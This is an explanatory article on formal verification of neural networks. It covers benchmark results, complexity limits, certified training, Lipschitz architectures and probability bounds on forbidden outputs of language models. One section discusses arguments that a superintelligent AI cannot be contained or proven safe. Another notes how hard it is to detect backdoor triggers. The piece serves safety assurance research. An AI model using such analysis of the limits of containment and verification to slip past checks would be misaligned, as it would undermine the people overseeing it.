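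The theorem's total also leaves out any vancomycin already in the patient's blood, which affects the first dose, because it counts only the doses the controller has given. This looks fixable, since the same induction works if the total includes the leftover drug and that drug's concentration is falling.

The theorem also does not cover whether the patient recovers, so a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

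According to Sirman and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues demonstrated the same approach on aircraft collision-avoidance benchmarks. Teuber's group starts from control rules that a proof assistant has shown to be safe for unlimited time, then uses them to derive a property for the network. Any network that satisfies this property has the same guarantee.

### Small classifiers around language models

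The competition's benchmark closest to a language model is safeNLP. It has two classifiers, one that must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and another that must recognise requests for medical advice. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converts the sentences into numbers, and each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs.

Each property covers one box around the variants of a sentence. Alpha,beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. The classifiers therefore failed somewhere in 61 per cent of the boxes despite being trained for robustness, though the failures may be at points that match no real sentence.

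A proof here guarantees that the classifier will recognise any sentence that Sentence-BERT places inside a certain box. It doesn't cover the chatbot's reply, which could still be false. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, but such a filter would be guaranteed only for sentences that fall inside the boxes.

### Transformers

Proving a property of the language model itself requires analyzing a transformer. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention step also multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, then applies an exponential function to turn scores into proportions. Bounds on one quantity therefore affect the bounds on another, and fixing whether each ReLU is active no longer reduces the network to a linear formula.

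Zonotopes, which PyRAT and CORA use, help with some of this. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For network A, with unknowns a and b, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b. Then z = 0.5a − 0.5b and −z = −0.5a + 0.5b. Adding them gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Multiplying two such expressions produces terms like a × b, which the verifier must replace with new, looser bounds.

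In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen published the preprint *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain represents sets of values, for example as intervals or zonotopes. Tools that use one usually prove local robustness, which for a language model could mean that the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same for all small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. Even for a large model, this guarantee would cover only one token after one prompt. A harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and a user can rephrase a request in ways that are numerically far from the original.

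### Bounding the probability of a forbidden output

For most language models, "the model never produces this text" is false, because the model's last step gives every token a probability above zero. If the software picks tokens at random using these probabilities, any text can appear, including a forbidden one. Software can prevent this by discarding unlikely tokens or filtering the output, but a guarantee about the model alone can only limit the probability of the forbidden text.

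*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates such limits for one prompt at a time. The method applies to rules like "Do not include this email address", where nothing later in the response can undo a violation. It does not apply to "Include a warning", because a response without a warning can still add one later.

The method builds a tree of possible responses, beginning with the empty one, and adds up three probabilities:

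- F, the probability of finished responses that obey the rule,
- V, the probability of responses that have already broken it, and
- O, the probability of unfinished responses that have not broken it so far.

F, V and O add up to 1. The probability that the model breaks the rule is at least V and at most V + O, because in the worst case every unfinished response will break it. If F is 0.90, V is 0.02 and O is 0.08, that probability is between 2 and 10 per cent. Extending the unfinished responses reduces O and brings the limits closer together.

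These limits are certain if the software calculates the model's probabilities correctly, because the method doesn't rely on sampling. It also doesn't analyze the weights, so it can handle much larger models than a verifier such as alpha,beta-CROWN can. The difficulty is the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences and 10^50 ten-token sequences. The method works well when a few likely responses account for most of the probability, which is more common for short answers than for essays.

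The result gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking this rule, for this prompt and this way of choosing tokens. A different prompt needs a new calculation. The rule must also be something that a program can check in the text, so "do no harm" again raises the problem of writing a specification. Even a small probability can matter at scale. A service that sends 100 million responses a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule, would break it about 100 times a day.

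Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, give guarantees that cover many prompts at once but are only probabilistic. Their method, LLMCert-B, uses sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The researchers define a probability distribution over such sets, for example by adding random text before the question, then draw a sample and check the model's responses for bias. From the results, they use standard statistics to calculate limits on the probability of an unbiased response, with a stated level of confidence.

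The calculation is the same as for any test that finds no failures. If 50 random samples produced no biased responses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of bias would be 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8 per cent. This works for a model of any size, including one that outsiders can use only through a company's website. But the limit applies only to prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, not to those from a user seeking a biased answer. The method also needs an automatic test for bias, and if that test misses biased responses, the limit will be too low.

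## Why does proof become so costly as networks grow?

A ReLU is undecided when it might be on or off. Splitting the proof into a case for each state is exact but can double the number of cases, while replacing the ReLU with straight lines takes little computation but loosens the bounds. Complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size, explains why nobody has found an exact method that is always fast.

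### Finding a counterexample and proving that there is none

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a fast method can check. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and packing problems that people have studied for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

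Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues argued in *Reluplex*. The opposite problem, proving that none exists, is coNP-complete. This means a counterexample is short evidence that a property fails, but there may be no short evidence that it holds. People often confuse the two problems. For example, the online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* calls proving a property NP-complete.

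Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network once. No known kind of evidence makes every true property this easy to check, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A proof that splits the problem into cases may have millions of them. Ladner and colleagues mention requiring tools to produce checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the verification competition.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as evidence that a counterexample exists. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and a fast method can find a suitable input or show that none matches the list. The input itself would be more obvious evidence, but it consists of real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange point out that Katz and colleagues had not shown that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to write them down.

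The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the undecided ReLUs rather than the infinitely many possible inputs. If the number of ReLUs is capped at 20, a verifier has to solve at most about a million linear problems, however many inputs and weights the network has, so it can finish in polynomial time.

### A logic formula as a network

To prove that a problem is NP-complete, researchers usually show that a solver for it could also solve a problem already known to be NP-complete. Here that problem is satisfiability: given a logical formula, can its variables be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true? Take this formula with three clauses:

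(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

The hard version of the problem has three variables in each clause. Formulas with two are easy to solve, but the translation works the same way for both.

Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which turns such formulas into networks with one hidden layer, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the weights. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a ReLU that returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

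- (a or b) becomes c1 = ReLU(1 − a − b).
- (not a or b) becomes c2 = ReLU(a − b).
- (a or not b) becomes c3 = ReLU(b − a).

The network's first output is y1 = 1 − c1 − c2 − c3.

| a | b | c1 | c2 | c3 | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only a = b = 1 gives y1 = 1, and it is the only assignment that makes all three clauses true.

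However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the formula has a fourth clause, (not a or not b), which becomes ReLU(a + b − 1). No assignment makes all four clauses true, but a = b = 0.5 makes all four ReLUs return 0, so y1 is 1. A second output excludes such inputs:

y2 = [a − ReLU(2a − 1)] + [b − ReLU(2b − 1)].

For inputs from 0 to 1, each bracket is the tent function from earlier, which is 0 only at the two ends. So y2 is 0 only when a and b are each exactly 0 or 1. For example, the input (0.5, 0.5) gives y2 = 1.

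The property to verify is that no values of a and b between 0 and 1 give both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. This is false for the formula with three clauses, since a = b = 1 is a counterexample. Adding the fourth clause makes it true, and proving it then means proving that the formula can't be satisfied. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

The network is not much larger than the formula. In the benchmark, a formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v ReLUs, so one with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 ReLUs, although there are about 10^30 possible assignments of its variables.

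*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out a mistake in the original proof in *Reluplex*. The proof had to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, but the condition it used to do so allows every number in that range. Later work repaired the mistake, and the result still holds.

### Simpler networks and harder questions

Simplifying the network doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one layer and very simple specifications. The 2022 version shows that it is still NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to one negative number, zero and one positive number.

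Other piecewise linear activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, also leave the verification problem in NP. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid involve exponentials, and the theory for them is much less settled. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every exact statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and exponentials. Verifiers avoid this question by working with bounds.

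The difficulty also depends on the property being proved. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), proving monotonicity or one kind of fairness for a ReLU network is coNP-complete, as is proving a limit on its output. Detecting a backdoor is harder. A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such as a small sticker, that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label to every image containing it. Deciding whether such a trigger exists combines a search for the pattern with a proof that it works on all images. Wurm shows that, for triggers built from a fixed set of values, this problem is one level above coNP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. Under the usual assumptions, a reasonable number of calls to a robustness verifier can't settle it.

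Verification is even harder when the weights are uncertain, for example because radiation flips bits in memory or an analogue chip stores weights imprecisely. Consider a network with no ReLUs and two layers of one unit each, which outputs w2 × w1 × x. This formula is linear in x if the weights are fixed, but contains a product of unknowns if they can vary. Larger networks without ReLUs are fast to verify when their weights are fixed. Wurm proves that with uncertain weights, verifying them is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if each weight can vary only slightly.

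Wurm describes two other settings in which verification remains hard. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed that for networks using a computer's finite-precision arithmetic, verifying specifications about individual bits is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and coNP. Soltanalian added random noise to every weight and showed that, under standard assumptions, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over that noise for every starting network. The hard cases therefore don't depend on precisely chosen weights.

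### How cheap bounds loosen with depth

Interval arithmetic avoids the exponential search, but it treats values as independent even when they aren't, which can make its ranges too wide. If p and q each lie between −1 and 1, one layer can compute s = (p + q)/2 and d = (p − q)/2, and the next can compute s + d and s − d, which are p and q again. Interval arithmetic puts s and d between −1 and 1, so it puts s + d and s − d between −2 and 2, twice the true range. Each further pair of such layers doubles the width again, so after 20 layers the ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

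CROWN would give the exact ranges here, because it keeps a formula in p and q and there are no ReLUs. Its bounds become loose at undecided ReLUs, whose inputs can be either negative or positive. The upper line for a ReLU is 0.5 too high at z = 0 when the inputs range from −1 to 1, and 1 too high when they range from −2 to 2. A loose range in one layer therefore makes the lines in the next layer looser.

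A loose bound can also create undecided ReLUs. The tent network's output never exceeds 0.5, but the best limit from single lines was 0.75. If the next layer contains ReLU(T − 0.6), that ReLU is always off. A verifier using the limit of 0.75 must allow for an input of up to 0.15, so it has to approximate this ReLU too. A later weight of 10 would turn that 0.15 into an error of up to 1.5. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same compounding, which often leaves the final bounds too loose to be conclusive.

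Das and colleagues studied a way to save work by reusing part of one proof in others. The verifier stores a set of intermediate values that it has already proved safe. If a new problem's values fall inside this set, the rest of the proof is already done. But a set that covers many problems has to treat a ReLU as undecided if it is undecided in any of them, and may then be too loose to prove anything. Their tool chooses whether to use these sets and where to store them. On average, it was only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method of reuse.

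### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines help only up to a point. For an undecided ReLU with input z and output r, the best linear constraints are r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and the upper line. These form a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph (a region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points). A method that puts a separate convex region around each ReLU can't do better than these triangles. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, after a 2019 paper by Salman and colleagues.

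For the tent network, T = ReLU(z) − 2ReLU(z − 0.5), the triangles allow an output that the network cannot produce. At z = 0.5, the first triangle allows a ReLU output of 0.75 and the second allows 0. Together these give T = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. Because the triangles allow this combination, no choice of lines can prove an upper bound below 0.75.

Treating the two ReLUs together solves the problem. As z goes from −1 to 1, the values of (z, ReLU(z), ReLU(z − 0.5)) follow a bent line with these corners:

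| Corner | T |
|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0 |

The smallest convex region containing this line has the same corners. A linear formula such as T reaches its maximum over the region at a corner, so the limit is 0.5, which is exact.

Methods such as k-ReLU and PRIMA get tighter bounds by analysing ReLUs in groups. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* describes the work as growing exponentially with group size, and a group containing every ReLU would bring back the original problem. Semidefinite programming, which tracks products of pairs of values, also gives tighter bounds, but the guide puts the work at the sixth power of the network's size, so doubling the network multiplies it by 64. Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into subproblems.

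In practice, single-ReLU bounds lose little on some networks and a lot on others. Of the true properties that alpha,beta-CROWN proved, SuperSimple, which doesn't split, proved 120 of 121 on the malbeware benchmark, 54 of 139 on the ACAS Xu networks, and 161 of 418 on the sentence classifiers. The sentence classifiers have only one hidden layer, so the loss can be large even in a shallow network. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

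It is also NP-hard to approximate, to within a constant factor, how far an input can move before its label changes, according to a result by Weng and colleagues cited in the guide. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, any fast method will therefore sometimes certify a distance far below the true one.

### Does computability theory rule verification out?

Some researchers go further and claim that proving an advanced AI safe is impossible, not just slow. Their argument rests on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

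Alfonseca and colleagues apply these results to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever does something unsafe. Someone could add an unsafe action to the end of an arbitrary program and give the result to the checker. The unsafe action happens only if the original program halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligent system would be general enough to run any program, so proving it safe would require such a checker.

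In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out that Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, whereas engineers need to know about one particular program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also argues that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

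A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of steps and stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise, and properties of ReLU networks that can be expressed in linear arithmetic are decidable.

Recurrent networks feed their own state back in at each step. Bollig includes a proof that if they can run for any number of steps, a basic question about them, the emptiness problem, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Results of this kind usually assume idealised arithmetic, in which numbers can have unlimited digits. Such numbers can store unlimited information, so a recurrent network that uses them can imitate any program. Transformers can do the same if they also use such numbers and their text can be of any length.

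A transformer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt has about 10^5,000 possible prompts. Checking them all would settle any question about its next token, so such questions are decidable, but there are far too many prompts to check.

The argument is stronger for an agent that can write programs, run them and store the results without a fixed limit, because whether it will ever take a certain action can then depend on whether an arbitrary program halts. CSER's suggestion not to build such systems is harder to adopt now than it was in 2021, because coding agents such as Claude Code are designed to write and run new programs.

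Although Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, it still allows a sound checker that sometimes answers "unknown". An agent could be restricted to programs that such a checker has approved, but this would also exclude some harmless ones. CSER doesn't claim that this would be easy, and warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when nothing makes them unpredictable in principle.

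### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness means that no complete verifier is fast on all networks unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. It doesn't show which networks are hard to verify, or how large they must be before a verifier fails.

The SAT ReLU benchmark is based directly on the hardness proof. It has 100 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100. Three others, NNV, n2v and ACT, found all 50 counterexamples but together proved only one of the remaining cases. Formulas of this size are small for modern logic solvers, but large enough ones would be beyond any known method.

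Size alone doesn't determine when proof becomes impractical. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* recommends complete methods only for networks with hundreds to a few thousand neurons, yet there are 18 proofs for VGG-16, which has over 13 million ReLUs. A network with 700 ReLUs can be harder to verify if most of them are undecided.

Engineers care about trained networks rather than ones built from logic formulas, and verifiers can settle many properties of trained networks. Across the six networks that Kaulen trained to make proofs easier, alpha,beta-CROWN settled 95 per cent of 60,000 robustness properties. Kaulen then built a competition benchmark of 60 instances, deliberately including some that had timed out, and alpha,beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

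## Can a network be designed or trained so that proofs succeed?

Kaulen's six networks were easier to verify than most because he had trained them with the verifier in mind. Adversarial training alone is not enough for this. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, illustrate the gap with two results on ImageNet photographs. One network resisted attacks of up to 4/255 per value on 57.70 per cent of photographs. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54 per cent, for changes a quarter as large and on shrunken photographs. (Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust.)

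Engineers who want proofs can train the network for them, or choose an architecture that has the property whatever its weights are.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that a bound allows for any permitted change to an image, whereas ordinary training uses the network's scores for the image itself. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit on the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the score of another label. Certified training uses this limit in the loss in place of the actual margin. Because the limit is a formula in the weights, gradient descent can improve it.

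Interval arithmetic gives a weighted sum a wider range when its weights are larger in magnitude. Training on the bounds it computes therefore tends to shrink the weights, which makes the network easier to verify but less flexible.

Suppose there are only two labels and the loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), a standard choice. One image might give these values:

| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
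|---|---|---|
| The original image | 2 | 0.13 |
| The worst altered image that an attack found | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| The lower limit from interval arithmetic | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 1.31. If the network is trained only on the attack, it gets no training on any worse image that the attack missed. Training only on the limit penalises the network for errors it may never make.

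De Palma and colleagues' method MTL-IBP mixes the two:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss from the attack) + α × (loss from interval arithmetic).

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.89. The best α depends on the size of the permitted changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, De Palma and colleagues found that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best for changes of up to 2/255, and about 0.5 for changes of up to 8/255. At 2/255, branch and bound can prove much that interval arithmetic cannot, so training needs only a small contribution from the interval loss. Branch and bound is less effective at 8/255.

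At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached a standard accuracy (on unaltered images) of 80.11 per cent and a certified accuracy of 63.24 per cent. Training with interval arithmetic alone gave 68.06 and 56.18 per cent, even with a wider network. At 8/255, MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy only from 34.97 to 35.44 per cent.

### Why the tightest bounds do not always train best

CROWN's linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but training with them does not always give higher certified accuracy. In the results that De Palma and colleagues collected, a method that used both kinds of bound reached 53.97 per cent for 2/255 and 33.38 per cent for 8/255, both lower than interval arithmetic alone. The comparison is rough because the results come from different papers and networks.

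De Palma and colleagues cite earlier findings that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. This can happen with CROWN, for example, because it gives a ReLU's lower line a slope of 0 when the ReLU's range is mostly negative and 1 when it is mostly positive. A tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump, and gradient descent works badly on a loss that jumps. Interval bounds change smoothly enough to avoid this problem.

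Training on a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss doesn't always give better results either. De Palma and colleagues trained networks with several values of α and three ways of combining attacks with intervals. They then closely estimated each network's worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin on 100 held-out images. The networks whose training loss came closest to this estimate did not have the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss. Overestimates gave a better balance at 2/255, and underestimates did at 8/255.

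### The 2026 figures

Ladner and colleagues report results on 10,000 images for each of the networks Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet has 200 categories. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest possible robust accuracy, the value if every unsettled property were true.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
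|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

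At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the normal network's, but its timeout rate is nearly eight points higher, so it could be the more robust of the two. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a better verifier could raise it without any change to the network.

Resolving the verifier's timeouts would not help much at a perturbation size of 8/255. The normal network classifies 21.7 per cent of the images correctly but without a proof. The verifier timed out on only 1.34 per cent of the images and found counterexamples for the other 20.36 per cent, where only a different network could do better.

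An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy with less computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, because an attack cannot succeed on an input for which a proof has ruled it out.

The verifier spent 1,000 seconds on each of the 2,994 properties it left unsettled, or about 35 days in total. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for certified training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran its complete verification on a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine.

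The certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent was measured on one test set, and it doesn't mean that the network is safe to use on two thirds of the images it will meet. An engineer would have to run the verifier again for each new image. The permitted changes also exclude ordinary ones such as a small rotation or a shadow.

Some published figures may also be slightly too high. De Palma and colleagues say they chose their training settings using the same images on which they reported results, and that this seems to be standard practice in the field.

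### Limiting how fast a network can change

Another approach is to build the network so that its output can't change quickly. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × (distance between x and y).

Distance here has the same meaning as in randomised smoothing. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when f is positive and "no" when it is negative, and f(x) = m for some positive m. For any input x′ at a distance d from x,

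f(x′) ≥ m − K × d.

This is positive whenever d is less than m/K, so the network's answer cannot change within that radius. Calculating the radius takes one run of the network and no search.

A good value of K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers always gives a valid one, but it may be much too large. Network A, which computes |x1 − x2|, has a true constant of √2. Its first layer, which produces z and −z, has a constant of 2, the ReLUs have a constant of 1, and the final sum has a constant of √2. The product is 2√2, twice the true constant, so using it would halve every certified radius. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply across the layers.

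A network can compute the same function without this loss. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (x1 − x2)/√2 and (x1 + x2)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and multiplying it by √2 gives |x1 − x2|. The rotation and the absolute value each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 because neither can increase distances. The multiplication has a constant of √2, so the product of the three is exactly √2.

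*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the same ingredients in networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Their weight tables are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect inputs without changing the distances between them, and their nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some of the numbers. An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so each step multiplies them by small rotations. The rotations are approximate, so the training procedure corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data.

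Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually through convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine the information.

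On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network has a standard accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255, without extra synthetic training images. The best earlier Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of 37.6 per cent without such images and 40.7 per cent with them. A LipNeXt network of the same size, trained to withstand larger input changes, has a standard accuracy of 41.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1.

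This guarantee is deterministic, applies to a network 14 times the size of VGG-16, and gives a radius for every input. But the radius is small. A distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph to change by less than a tenth of a step each.

These figures are not comparable with those for Kaulen's networks because the permitted changes differ. On a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 2/255 per value rules out changing one value by 36/255 but allows changes to all 3,072 values at once, up to a Euclidean distance of 111/255.

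Larger LipNeXt networks did better, and width helped more than depth. On 400 ImageNet categories, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4 to 26.2 per cent, but a further increase to 128 layers added only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues also note that a transformer's attention step has no straightforward Lipschitz limit. LipNeXt leaves attention out, so its results do not carry over directly to language models.

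Other architectures limit the effect of changing each input value by up to a set amount, the kind of change used in Kaulen's tests. One of them, SortNet, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2022, about five points above Kaulen's best network. At 8/255, then, Kaulen's networks can only be the state of the art among ordinary ReLU networks, although Ladner and colleagues describe them as state of the art without that limit. At 2/255, SortNet's 56.94 per cent is well below Kaulen's 66.04 per cent.

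### Monotone networks and constrained outputs

Monotonicity is easier to build in. If every weight in a ReLU network is at least 0, raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so no value passed to the next layer falls either. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the network's output can't fall.

The competition's benchmarks instead check monotonicity after training. Collins Aerospace's properties for aircraft components cover shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from selected test inputs, whereas non-negative weights would guarantee monotonicity for all inputs.

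Non-negative weights also exclude some monotone functions. A ReLU network with only these weights can get steeper as an input rises but cannot level off, so it cannot represent a benefit that stops growing after a certain dose. Adding steps that take the minimum of several values solves this, because the minimum of two increasing functions is also increasing.

A final layer can enforce a constraint on the output directly. For the vancomycin controller, let N be the dose that the network proposes, c the current concentration and p the rise in the peak per unit of dose. The final layer could give

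dose = min(ReLU(N), (safe limit − c)/p).

Then p × dose is at most the safe limit minus c, so c + p × dose never exceeds the limit if c starts within it. This holds for any weights, including random ones, so a verifier would not need to examine the network to check this property.

A rule for one region may also do little just outside it. An engineer could guarantee ACAS Xu's property 3 with an if-statement that forbids "clear of conflict", but the property applies only up to 1,800 feet, so the system might still advise "clear of conflict" at 1,801 feet.

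Some constraints are much harder to enforce. In an electricity grid, changing one generator's output to keep it within its limit can overload a line or upset the balance of power elsewhere, so the final layer would have to solve a system of nonlinear equations. Correcting the output for one input at a time can't enforce local robustness, because that property concerns how the outputs for different inputs are related.

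### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.54 per cent for Kaulen's normal network at 2/255 and 57.19 per cent at 8/255. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the categories overlap or lie too close together.

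Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the right label is "yes" for positive numbers and "no" for negative ones. A classifier that switches at 0 is perfectly accurate. But if its label must also stay the same when the input changes by up to 0.1, it fails for every input between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of all inputs. Moving the switching point does not help, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90 per cent. If no inputs fell between −0.1 and 0.1, the requirement would not reduce accuracy.

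Zhang and Sun generalise this using the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. They treat requiring robustness as spreading each example's label over the region around it, which blurs the categories into one another. They prove that this blurring cannot reduce the Bayes error, and derive an upper limit on certified accuracy.

The limit works well on a simple task where the exact distribution of the inputs is known. For two interlocking crescents of points, the calculated limit is 85.72 per cent, and a network with certified training reached 84.24 per cent. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the limit is 67.49 per cent, only 1.45 points above Kaulen's best result.

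The CIFAR-10 limit is much less certain, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small smooth bump around each sample image. With 3,072 dimensions and only 60,000 images, this estimate may show overlap between classes where there is none. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of the unblurred images at about 5 per cent or less, so most of the claimed 32.51 per cent loss comes from changes of two brightness steps. People can hardly see such changes and would almost always give the changed image the same label, which suggests that a much more robust classifier is possible.

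Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real categories are well separated. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This shows that some images are ambiguous, but not that a change of two brightness steps makes many more images ambiguous.

Researchers can also require only probabilistic robustness, which lets the label change for a small share of the altered images in a region. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the Bayes error still limits accuracy under this weaker requirement, but only as much as it would under full robustness over a much smaller region.

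Better methods have meanwhile raised standard and certified accuracy together, so at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable. These are results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Method | Year | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| COLT | 2020 | 78.4% | 60.5% |
| MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues | 2023 | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen's normal network | 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% |

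Progress at 8/255 has been much slower for ordinary ReLU networks, whose certified accuracy has stayed close to 35 per cent.

Some of the loss comes from a shortage of training images. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set of a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent, and its certified accuracy at a distance of 108/255 rose from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improves certified training by having the network learn from a second network that already resists attacks. It reports gains in line with the best recent advances, but the method needs more computation in training or verification.

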